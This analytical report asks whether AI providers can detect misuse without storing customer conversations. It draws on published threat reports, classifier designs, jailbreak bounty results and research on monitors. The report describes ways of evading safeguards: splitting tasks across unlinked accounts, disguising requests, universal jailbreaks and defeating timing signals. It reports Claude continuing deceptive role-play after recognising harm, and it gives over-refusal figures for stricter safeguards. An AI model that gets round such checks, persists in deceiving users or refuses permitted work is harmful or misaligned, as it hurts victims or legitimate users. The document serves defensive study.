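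Published results from customers' real traffic would be hard to interpret because nobody would know how many attacks had taken place. If EFS produced ten Safety Cases at a bank in a month, the bank might have faced ten attacks or a hundred, so a low count could mean either few attacks or poor detection.

Simulated attacks would avoid this problem. Testers could run a known set of multi-session attacks through the accounts of customers who agreed to take part, and count how many produced an alert. They could run the same attacks through accounts with ordinary logging for comparison, then repeat the test with some records missing or with an attack divided between two customers. This would measure how much detection the provider loses by giving up custody of the data, without anyone at the provider reading a real client's data.

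The claim that detection doesn't require the provider to hold the data is well supported as a point about design, because software can analyse text on somebody else's disk and both companies now offer systems built to do so. It is still unknown whether PSP and EFS detect misuse about as well as a full log. There is reason to doubt that PSP does so for attacks made up of a few innocent-looking questions, because it relies on referred and sampled requests.

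## How much misuse shows only across many requests

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some serious misuse is visible only across many requests, but neither says how much. The amount depends partly on how the misuse becomes visible. If each request is slightly suspicious, a provider can add up suspicion scores without storing any text. Other misuse involves no suspicious individual requests and appears only when somebody reads several together.

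### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary one to send a certain kind of suspicious request. Each such request then multiplies the odds that the account that sent it is malicious by 1.3.

| Suspicious requests from one account | Odds multiplied by | Odds that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 100,000 |
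| 1 | 1.3 | 1 to 77,000 |
| 11 | 18 | 1 to 5,600 |
| 22 | 320 | 1 to 310 |
| 44 | 103,000 | About even |

A single request is very weak evidence of misuse, but after 44 requests an account is as likely to be malicious as innocent, and after 62 the odds that it is malicious exceed 100 to 1. If the attacker divides the 44 requests evenly among four accounts that the provider can't link, each account sends only 11. A provider that investigated every account with 11 such requests would investigate about 5,600 innocent customers for each malicious one.

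The example assumes that each request is independent evidence, but often it isn't. A security professional who asks one question about break-ins will probably ask dozens more for work, and after the first few, further questions reveal little about whether the person is malicious. If every four related requests provide only as much evidence as one, 44 requests count as 11, and the odds stay at 1 to 5,600 even though all 44 came from a single account.

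It also assumes that every request is suspicious. If instead 13% of a malicious account's requests are suspicious, compared with 10% of an ordinary account's, a suspicious request still multiplies the odds by 1.3. But each request that is not suspicious multiplies them by about 0.97, because such requests make up a slightly smaller share of a malicious account's traffic. It would then typically take about 2,500 requests to reach even odds, and a person typing questions might need months to send that many.

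For this arithmetic, a provider needs to keep only one number per account. It can update the number after each request and delete the text, so zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't rule the method out. The provider must also count requests that score too low to be flagged, and the classifier's error rates limit how accurate the result can be.

### When only the combination is suspicious

Suppose that one in 100 ordinary accounts asks question A and one in 100 asks question B, and that the same rates hold for malicious accounts. Neither question alone is evidence of misuse. But ordinary users ask them for unrelated reasons, so only about one ordinary account in 10,000 asks both. Every malicious account that asks A also asks B, so one in 100 asks both. Seeing both questions from an account therefore raises the odds that it is malicious by a factor of 100.

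A running total of scores misses a pair of questions that is dangerous only in combination, because each question on its own leaves the odds of misuse unchanged. A provider that already knew the pair was dangerous could record that an account had asked one of the questions, without keeping its text. To discover a pair that nobody had thought of, the provider has to compare the text of past requests.

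Even then, the odds have risen only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The provider would need several such pairs, or a pair that ordinary people almost never ask, before it could reasonably act. Stored text makes it possible to detect this kind of misuse, though doing so may still be difficult.

### Anthropic's published cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report cited above for its cyber cases, covers roughly 40 operations of several kinds. Anthropic's earlier *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers one campaign in detail. The table lists the cases most relevant to whether single requests were enough to detect misuse.

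| Case | Scale and duration | What first drew attention | Was the account exempt from storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Claude's reasoning, attributed to Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Relaying customers' questions to Claude, attributed to Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Iranian malware for domestic surveillance | Free accounts in 16 one-person organisations; duration not stated | Not stated | No, because these were free consumer accounts |
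| Guided weapons in Yemen | Three weapons programmes over many sessions | An internal investigation | Not stated |
| Buying goods for Russian defence customers | Five lines of work; duration not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fake dating profiles | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Research on the chikungunya virus | A platform with dozens of users, from May 2026 | A real-time check blocked a request | Partly |
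| Chinese espionage | About 30 targets, found in September 2025 | The attack's "sustained nature" | Not stated |

Anthropic usually gives much more detail about what an operation did than about how it discovered the operation. An "internal investigation" could have started with a classifier result, an odd payment or a search of stored conversations.

#### Copying a model's answers

The Alibaba case is the largest distillation attack Anthropic has measured, but it is a poor example of misuse that shows only across many requests. According to Anthropic, the operators added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so they could train Alibaba's Qwen models on it. A real-time check can look for such an instruction in a single request.

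The difficulty was linking the accounts. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, a volume that a busy software company could also send. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised where the traffic came from. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

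Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in these networks, and then tries to attribute the accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Much of that evidence would still be available under zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic accuses Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, of secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The almost 300,000 requests went through 5,380 accounts, an average of only five or six per account a day, so the volume from one account would not have looked strange. The questions were genuine and came from people who believed they were using Moonshot's model, so a real-time check of a typical question would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had to connect the accounts to see what was happening.

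#### Work split into innocent pieces

In at least four cases in the September report, Anthropic says explicitly that the individual pieces looked innocent or didn't reveal the whole. These are the Iranian malware, the Yemeni weapons, the Russian purchasing and the dating apps. In some of them, though, single requests gave away more than this suggests.

Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian operator's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Several refused requests for malware are already grounds for suspicion, so a running score that counted refusals could have flagged the account for closer attention, even if every later task scored zero. The operator's use of accounts in 16 organisations would have weakened that signal, unless Anthropic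 could link the accounts.

The group in Yemen used Claude to write software that steers rockets and missiles. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session showed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards still blocked many of its requests, which left a record that didn't depend on storing the successful ones. The text of later sessions also showed Anthropic that the work had reached real hardware, which a count of blocked requests couldn't have shown. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group returned to Claude to work out why the test had failed.

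In the purchasing case, a manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls each of these requests "individually mundane". But the manager also had it write briefings for a superior that openly described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. A classifier trained to recognise sanctions evasion might have caught one of those briefings without seeing anything else.

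The dating apps come closest to misuse that can't be detected in any single conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, while advertising the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Nothing in a conversation showed that the user was paying for messages they believed a person was writing.

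Claude's reasoning identified the harm in a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, but Claude carried on in character. Better real-time checks might therefore have caught some of the misuse. Metadata could also have led to bans, because most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude in violation of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic could have closed those accounts without learning about the apps, but then it couldn't have warned Apple and Google, or the other AI companies whose models the operation used.

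#### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

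Anthropic says that eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This confirms that something about the activity over time exposed the attack, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's systems were adding up scores, measuring volume or comparing text.

The campaign's metadata alone would have looked unusual, because at its peak it reached several operations a second, faster than any person could work, and it sent Claude far more data than Claude returned. In the earlier example with mixed requests, an account needed about 2,500 requests to reach even odds. At two requests a second, that takes about 20 minutes, so attacks run by AI agents may quickly produce enough weak evidence if they don't spread it over too many accounts. Speed alone isn't proof of misuse, though, because legitimate security testing with agents can also be very fast.

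Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning more accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Stored text was probably more important for this investigation than for detecting the operation in the first place. A provider with only scores could have banned the first accounts but would have struggled to tell which organisations the group had broken into.

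#### A case that involved zero data retention

The chikungunya case is the only one in the September report in which Anthropic describes someone using ZDR to hide content. In May 2026, a real-time check blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

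The platform used a ZDR service for its users' requests. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, to help build the platform. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how it learned what the platform did, but the conversations outside ZDR are a likely source. If the developers had kept all their use inside the ZDR service, they might have revealed much less.

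After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR). The exemption therefore helped people Anthropic had never approved, and vetting the partners' own staff would not have prevented this.

This case also shows why a real-time check can catch one request and miss the next. Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus as removing biological functions instead of adding them, and Claude helped edit those documents. Someone who had read the blocked application could recognise the project despite the new wording, but a classifier that saw only the new wording would have had less evidence to judge by.

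### OpenAI's influence cases

Two of OpenAI's reports from 2026 describe covert influence operations, in which people hide who is behind a political message. One of them, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One cluster wrote social media comments and made images blaming data centres for higher household electricity prices. Any resident with a large bill could write such a comment, so a provider checking only that comment would have no reason to block it.

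The operators' other requests revealed more. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. They also had ChatGPT write and polish internal work reports, which showed how they were trying to avoid exposure.

The same habit appears in a Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research organisation that recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using it to produce the campaign's public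 material. OpenAI gave the operation the most severe impact rating of any it had disrupted.

ZDR doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so these operators probably had no exemption, and OpenAI could read the reports. A single report might have been enough to expose the operation without comparison with other requests, but a person or an automated system would still have had to recognise an internal memo about a fake think tank as evidence of misuse.

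The cases therefore include misuse that is fully evident in a single request but that no classifier is yet designed to detect. Neither side's argument covers this kind of misuse well. The provider could still find it later in stored text, without comparing requests.

### Studies of monitors with and without a history

A "stateless" monitor evaluates each request alone, while a "stateful" one also considers earlier requests. Researchers usually compare the two on decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden task into requests that each look acceptable and then combines the answers. Experiments have an advantage over providers' reports because the researchers know how many attacks they ran.

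*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a test based on difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models consistently refused. The simulated attacker could use a weaker model for part of the work, and the defender could follow a user's questions across separate conversations. Decomposition, which splits a task into smaller requests, worked better for the attacker than the best existing single-message and multi-message methods for tricking a model directly.

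The researchers then built a stateful monitor that looked for clusters of harmful questions among many separate ones. It reduced misuse, but decomposition attacks still often got past it, even though it had access to the text. A provider that counted every decomposition attack as a loss from ZDR would therefore overestimate the loss, because it would have missed many of those attacks even with the text retained.

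In that test, the defender knew which questions came from the same user. An attacker with several accounts can hide this. *TwinGate* (2026) criticises early stateful monitors for following only one session, since attackers can in effect reset the monitor's memory by spreading their questions over several sessions or identities. It also cites an earlier benchmark, CASE-Bench, as evidence that stateless checks miss intentions spread over harmless-looking messages and wrongly flag complicated but legitimate work. If that is right, keeping a history could also spare some innocent customers from being flagged.

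TwinGate is a stateful defence for traffic that the provider can't trace to particular users, so it has to connect requests without account names. Its developers trained and tested it on a large collection of ordinary requests, openly malicious ones and malicious tasks split into pieces. They report that it substantially outperformed the stateless and stateful methods they compared it with, including against attackers who adapted to it.

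A defence that outperforms others may still not be good enough for a service with many innocent users. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 91 tasks an attacker might attempt and 11,393 harmless requests that called for the same capabilities. Under their strict limits, a policy could deny at most 1% of those harmless requests (about 114) and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

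All ten policies either failed to stop the attacks or denied too many legitimate requests. One policy was given the exact technical operation each request served, which a real provider wouldn't know, but it still failed because innocent users need the same operations. Even if a provider knows that one user wants to scan a network, it can't tell from that whether a different user's question about passwords is part of the same plan.

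Sun and colleagues also studied attackers who follow a fixed plan and don't retry after a refusal. They proved that how well any defence can balance stopping these attackers against serving innocent users depends entirely on how the innocent requests for the same capabilities are grouped. A monitor that can group all of an attacker's requests together can stop the attack. They conclude that effective defences need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, barriers to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

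Keeping every prompt for 30 days doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person, which weakens the case for stored records. Payment details, identity checks and network addresses may show this, and the provider can keep those even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). For an attack divided among many unlinked accounts, better identity checks might help more than a longer log.

The study's test was a hard one, though, because its policies had to decide whether to deny requests, and the harmless requests were designed to resemble the attacker's. A provider can respond to a doubtful result by investigating instead of blocking anybody, and it can wait for more evidence. Stored text makes that slower approach possible. The approach is less useful when a task needs only a few requests, because the attacker may have everything they need before the investigation starts.

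### What providers can't report

These studies can show that a monitor misses attacks, but not how common such attacks are among real customers. The published cases can't show how common they are either, because providers can report only the misuse they noticed.

Anthropic says its roughly 40 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no broader figures for the scale of the misuse it detects. The number of these cases that involved many requests would therefore reflect Anthropic's choice of examples as much as its users' behaviour.

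Large operations are also more likely to be discovered. Suppose each request in a hidden operation has a one in 1,000 chance of attracting an investigator. An operation of ten requests then has about a 1% chance of discovery, and one of 5,000 requests has more than a 99% chance. Even if small operations were far more common, published reports would consist mostly of large ones. Those reports would also make running scores look more useful than they are, since large operations produce far more weak evidence than small ones.

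The bias is worst for exempt accounts, because the provider may have no text from which to write a case study. The single ZDR case in Anthropic's report therefore isn't evidence that misuse under ZDR is either rare or common. In that case, a real-time check caught the request that started the investigation.

Other companies also hold some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The chikungunya platform's developers built a way to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Even if Anthropic had stored everything it received after that, it would have had mainly the harmless-looking requests.

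Providers learn about some of the misuse they miss from outsiders. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its report through tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI, which had seen similar activity on its own platform. Without those tips, Anthropic might have found the two operations later or not at all, even though the operators had accounts on its platform. It credits its internal detection systems with finding two of the other operations and its own investigations with finding the remaining five.

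The September report contains one case of misuse aimed at a model for which Anthropic normally requires storage. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results, according to Anthropic. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because its staff considered their safeguards weaker. The case supports the value of real-time protection on Fable, but it doesn't show what stored records added because Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the attempt.

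Anthropic comes closest to a count in biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the worrying ones a single request would have revealed, and its search could cover only text that had been kept.

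Providers could make their reports much more informative by stating what first drew attention to each case and whether any of the accounts had an exemption. A precise description of the signal might help attackers avoid it, but a broad label such as "real-time check", "account data", "search of stored text" or "outside tip" would reveal little. After a few dozen cases, readers could see from the labels how often the provider had depended on text that an exemption would have removed.

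## How far real-time checks and records without content can fill the gap

A provider that has agreed not to store a customer's text can still check each request as it arrives and keep records about the account that sent it. Real-time checks are now good at catching requests that look dangerous on their own, at least in biology and cybersecurity. Account records are good for detecting fake accounts and bulk copying. Neither helps much to detect misuse by someone at an approved company who sends a modest number of ordinary-looking requests.

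### How a real-time check scores a conversation

Anthropic's researchers have described one such system in detail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. They trained the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. The system works like this:

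1. As Claude writes its answer, a probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) for signs of harm. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. The system averages the recent scores, so one alarming word isn't enough to trigger it.
3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
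4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. If the result is too high, it stops the answer.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the second classifier gives it a score of −2, with higher scores suggesting harm. The combined score is 0.75. A provider would block this answer if its threshold were 0.5 but allow it if the threshold were 1. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

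The second classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic's earlier classifiers read them separately, and attackers exploited this. Some told Claude to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the instruction. Others scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked Claude to put them back together. A classifier can catch this second method because all the pieces are in one conversation.

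OpenAI uses a similar design. Its *GPT-5.6* system card (the safety document published with the model) describes a fast classifier that first picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses of its stronger models, OpenAI can also pause an answer partway through while it separately checks whether the answer is harmful.

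### What the checks catch and what they cost

Anthropic had outside testers attack four versions of its system and offered rewards for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing cost, compared with the oldest | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
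|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that real-time checks have become less burdensome. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newest version in the table refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. With a burden this small, a provider has little reason not to check every request from every customer, including customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

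The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against the version with a probe, and they would have expected one or two if it were only as secure as the earlier two-stage version. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks of the two-stage version that worked on every question, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

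These results show how hard the system is to break, but not what share of misuse it catches. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.6 come closer to measuring that share. The company's real-time system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline ones, so the system may do better on typical misuse. But experts could recognise the examples as high-risk, so the figures don't measure how well the system handles a harmless-looking request that forms part of an attack.

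OpenAI worries less about a single miss because it expects a serious attacker to need many answers. The arithmetic supports this if the misses are independent. If each high-risk answer has a 19.4% chance of getting through, an attacker who needs ten has less than one chance in ten million of getting them all on the first try. A check that caught only one request in five would still block at least one of the ten about 89% of the time.

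The misses often aren't independent, though. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, can use it every time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long agent tasks. The institute had help that real attackers wouldn't have, including access to the monitor's reasoning and exact rules. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more like them.

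A jailbreak can also make the model less useful, which gives the provider some extra protection, but providers can't rely on this effect. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising requests and answers on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. But OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. When nothing blocked its answers, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further fixes.

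OpenAI's next major model was harder to jailbreak. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it then addressed.

The same document shows the drawbacks that stricter safeguards can have. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested whether the two models refused harmful biology requests and answered harmless ones.

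| Model, with safeguards on | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests the newer model would refuse 167 more harmful ones and about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Real users probably ask easier questions than SecureBio's, so the ratio could be much lower. Still, when misuse is rare, a small rise in false refusals affects far more harmless users than attackers.

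All these figures concern biology, cybersecurity and other weapons, so they don't show how well real-time checks catch fraud, sanctions evasion or covert political messaging, which made up much of the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. The checks also vary by model. According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic described the biology safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 as less stringent and aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic offers ZDR more freely on its less capable models, so some exempt customers may be using models with weaker checks.

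A real-time check also can't detect misuse when it isn't running. In spring 2026, according to The Next Web, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The exposure lasted about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

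### Stricter blocking for customers without logs

A provider that can't review a doubtful request later can refuse it immediately. OpenAI has said it does this for some ZDR customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a model from early 2026, sets out different cybersecurity rules for customers with and without ZDR.

Suppose two people ask GPT-5.4 for help combining several software flaws into one attack, and the model doesn't refuse. One has zero data retention (ZDR) and hasn't joined Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders. OpenAI blocks that person's message if a classifier finds a high risk of harm. The other person doesn't have ZDR, so OpenAI relies on monitoring the account and taking action afterwards.

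OpenAI made its real-time checks stricter for customers whose text it couldn't analyse later. This is good evidence that it considers later analysis valuable, at least for cybersecurity, because it would have had no reason to do this if the real-time checks had worked just as well alone. OpenAI didn't apply the stricter checks to ZDR users in Trusted Access, so it was apparently willing to rely on knowing who those users were instead of analysing their text later.

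The difference between the two groups has probably narrowed since then. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI was scanning all conversations and blocking high-risk answers for everyone outside its trusted programmes. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, still describes extra checks on individual requests from ZDR organisations. A block can come mid-answer, which could interrupt a long task. OpenAI warns that the checks may sometimes flag legitimate security work, but doesn't say how much more often this happens to ZDR customers.

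OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that strict rules can prevent a lot of useful work. Defenders build working demonstrations of attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with the access given to users approved under a programme called Daybreak Blue. The standard rules affected finding and fixing flaws much less, so a company that only wants to repair its own software may hardly notice the restrictions.

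A security firm that wants both a less restricted model and no stored text may have to choose, because OpenAI is more reluctant to grant both than either one alone. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR). The company's developer guide says that approval for trusted access doesn't automatically include ZDR.

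Anthropic hasn't announced stricter blocking for ZDR customers, and its conditions for using Claude Fable with ZDR don't mention a lower blocking threshold. Instead, it started with broad blocking for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable model.

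In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow more harmless questions, which cut these transfers by about 85% in its tests. People could now use Fable to interpret lab results or study biology, though the classifier still transferred questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Less than a month later, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR. It had therefore loosened the biology check shortly before giving up some customers' stored records. One would expect the opposite if it were using stricter blocking to make up for the missing text. Anthropic may have thought the new classifier was accurate enough, since it had tested whether the classifier still caught harmful and ambiguous research.

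Stricter blocking can compensate only for misuse that looks at least slightly suspicious. A provider can refuse more of these requests by lowering its threshold for blocking. But if an attacker asks a question that thousands of system administrators also ask, the provider would have to refuse the administrators too. This problem occurred in the tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier.

A provider could partly avoid this drawback by being stricter only with suspicious accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious set of limits, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under those limits, the model refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. To use this with a ZDR customer, OpenAI would need to store the account's risk level but none of its text. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether it does this. The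 method also works only if something has already raised suspicion, so it wouldn't stop a careful intruder using a bank's account with a clean history.

### What account records can reveal

Metadata is most useful when the way somebody uses an account is itself suspicious. The table lists some patterns a provider could look for without reading a prompt.

| Record | What it might reveal | How someone could hide it |
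|---|---|---|
| Payment details | One person paying for many accounts | Virtual cards or resellers |
| Network addresses | Accounts run from one place, or a login from an unusual country | Home internet connections in many places |
| Volume | Bulk copying of a model's answers | Spreading requests over many accounts |
| Timing | Software sending requests faster than a person could, or one operator running many accounts | Random delays |
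| Classifier results | Repeated attempts to get forbidden answers | Requests that score low |

Timing can be strong evidence that accounts are linked. If two unrelated accounts each stop work at a random minute of the day, the chance that they stop in the same minute is one in 1,440. When 20 accounts stop in the same minute, and do so again the next night, they almost certainly have a common operator or follow the same schedule. The provider still has to rule out innocent causes, such as a company that shuts down its software every midnight, and an attacker can defeat this test by adding a few random delays.

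Account farms are a good target for detection without stored content because the accounts often break the rules however their owners use them. If someone opens thousands of accounts under false names to copy a model's answers, the provider has grounds to close them without knowing which answers that person wanted.

But few of those accounts are likely to be exempt from monitoring. The typical exempt customer is a large company, and Anthropic can learn much less from metadata about what people inside it are doing. Suppose a bank gives 20,000 employees an internal assistant built on Claude. The requests may all come from the bank's servers under one account with one payer. If an intruder takes over an employee's login and asks the assistant 50 questions, Anthropic may see no new address, no new payment and no noticeable change in volume. The bank is better placed to notice that the employee's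 login was used from another country.

Customers can restore some of this detail by attaching a unique code, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier, to each user's requests. The code lets OpenAI count suspicious requests from one user of a product without knowing the person's name, even under ZDR. If the customer doesn't send codes, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation when its suspicious traffic passes a threshold, whereas codes let it restrict a single user. This gives honest customers a good reason to send them, but a dishonest customer could give the same person a new code every day.

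Even automated monitoring is weaker when the provider can't link requests. GPT-6 Astra has a separate monitor that checks for AI agents doing things their users didn't ask for. It normally follows an agent's reasoning and actions together, but some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still check these requests and send alerts, but it can't connect them into one task or automatically pause the conversation.

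Derived scores could fill more of the gap if they described the request instead of only rating its danger. OpenAI's slower monitor already sorts answers by the kind of threat they might involve. A provider could keep those categories after deleting the text. The record for one account might read "network scanning, software flaw, remote access, hiding activity". None of these proves an attack, but the sequence is much more informative than four low scores. Such a record could also catch the case Aleah Houze describes, where two innocent-looking questions are asked in separate conversations.

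The same record could also come from a company testing its own defences. Finer categories might help separate attackers from defenders, but they reveal more about the customer. A law firm might not mind a provider keeping the label "cybersecurity: low risk", but it would probably object to "draft merger agreement, airline industry". If a provider keeps adding detail to its labels, they eventually become a summary of the conversation, and some customers would consider storing that summary a breach of the promise not to keep the conversation.

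### What encrypted messaging suggests

Messaging services faced a similar loss when they adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Riana Pfefferkorn surveyed online services that collectively have billions of users about how they detect abuse. Pfefferkorn called a method "content-dependent" if it requires the service to be able to read users' files and messages at will, and "content-oblivious" otherwise. Scanning every message is content-dependent, while user reporting is content-oblivious because the service sees a message only when a recipient chooses to pass it on.

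More services used reporting features than any other way of detecting abuse, though their reporting tools didn't consistently cover all the kinds of abuse that users might meet. The services' views on what worked best depended on the problem, according to Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*:

| Kind of abuse | What the services found most useful |
|---|---|
| Images of child sexual abuse | Automated scanning, by strong consensus |
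| Other child sexual exploitation | A tie between content-dependent and content-oblivious methods |
| Spam | A tie between content-dependent and content-oblivious methods |
| The other kinds in the survey | Reports from users |

The result for spam fits what one would expect of AI providers, because spammers, like people who copy a model's answers in bulk, need many accounts and send a lot of traffic. A service can often find them without reading much content. The survey gives some evidence that losing access to content does limited damage to the detection of high-volume abuse. However, it records which methods the services thought were useful, not how much abuse each method caught.

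The result for other kinds of abuse is much less reassuring for AI providers, because it depends on user reports. Someone who receives a threat over an encrypted service has the message and a reason to report it, but when somebody asks a model to write a threat, the only user in the conversation is the one who wanted it. The victim may later receive an email or find that a computer has been broken into, but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. For example, the 25,000 people who talked to Claude through the fake dating profiles described earlier thought they were talking to humans, so they had no reason to complain to Anthropic.

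Some users of AI products could still make useful reports. A person who knowingly talks to a chatbot on a company's website can report a bad answer, and an employee can report a colleague. But a user who gets the help they wanted with a fraud will rarely report themselves.

AI providers have one large advantage over encrypted messaging services because they can read every request while they answer it. OpenAI and Anthropic can check ZDR traffic and block it, whereas a service with end-to-end encryption can't run a classifier on its own servers over messages it can't decrypt. This matters most for images of child abuse, where the surveyed services most wanted to scan content. OpenAI still scans the images that ZDR customers submit and keeps the ones it flags, so an opt-out removes little of the detection that encryption would prevent.

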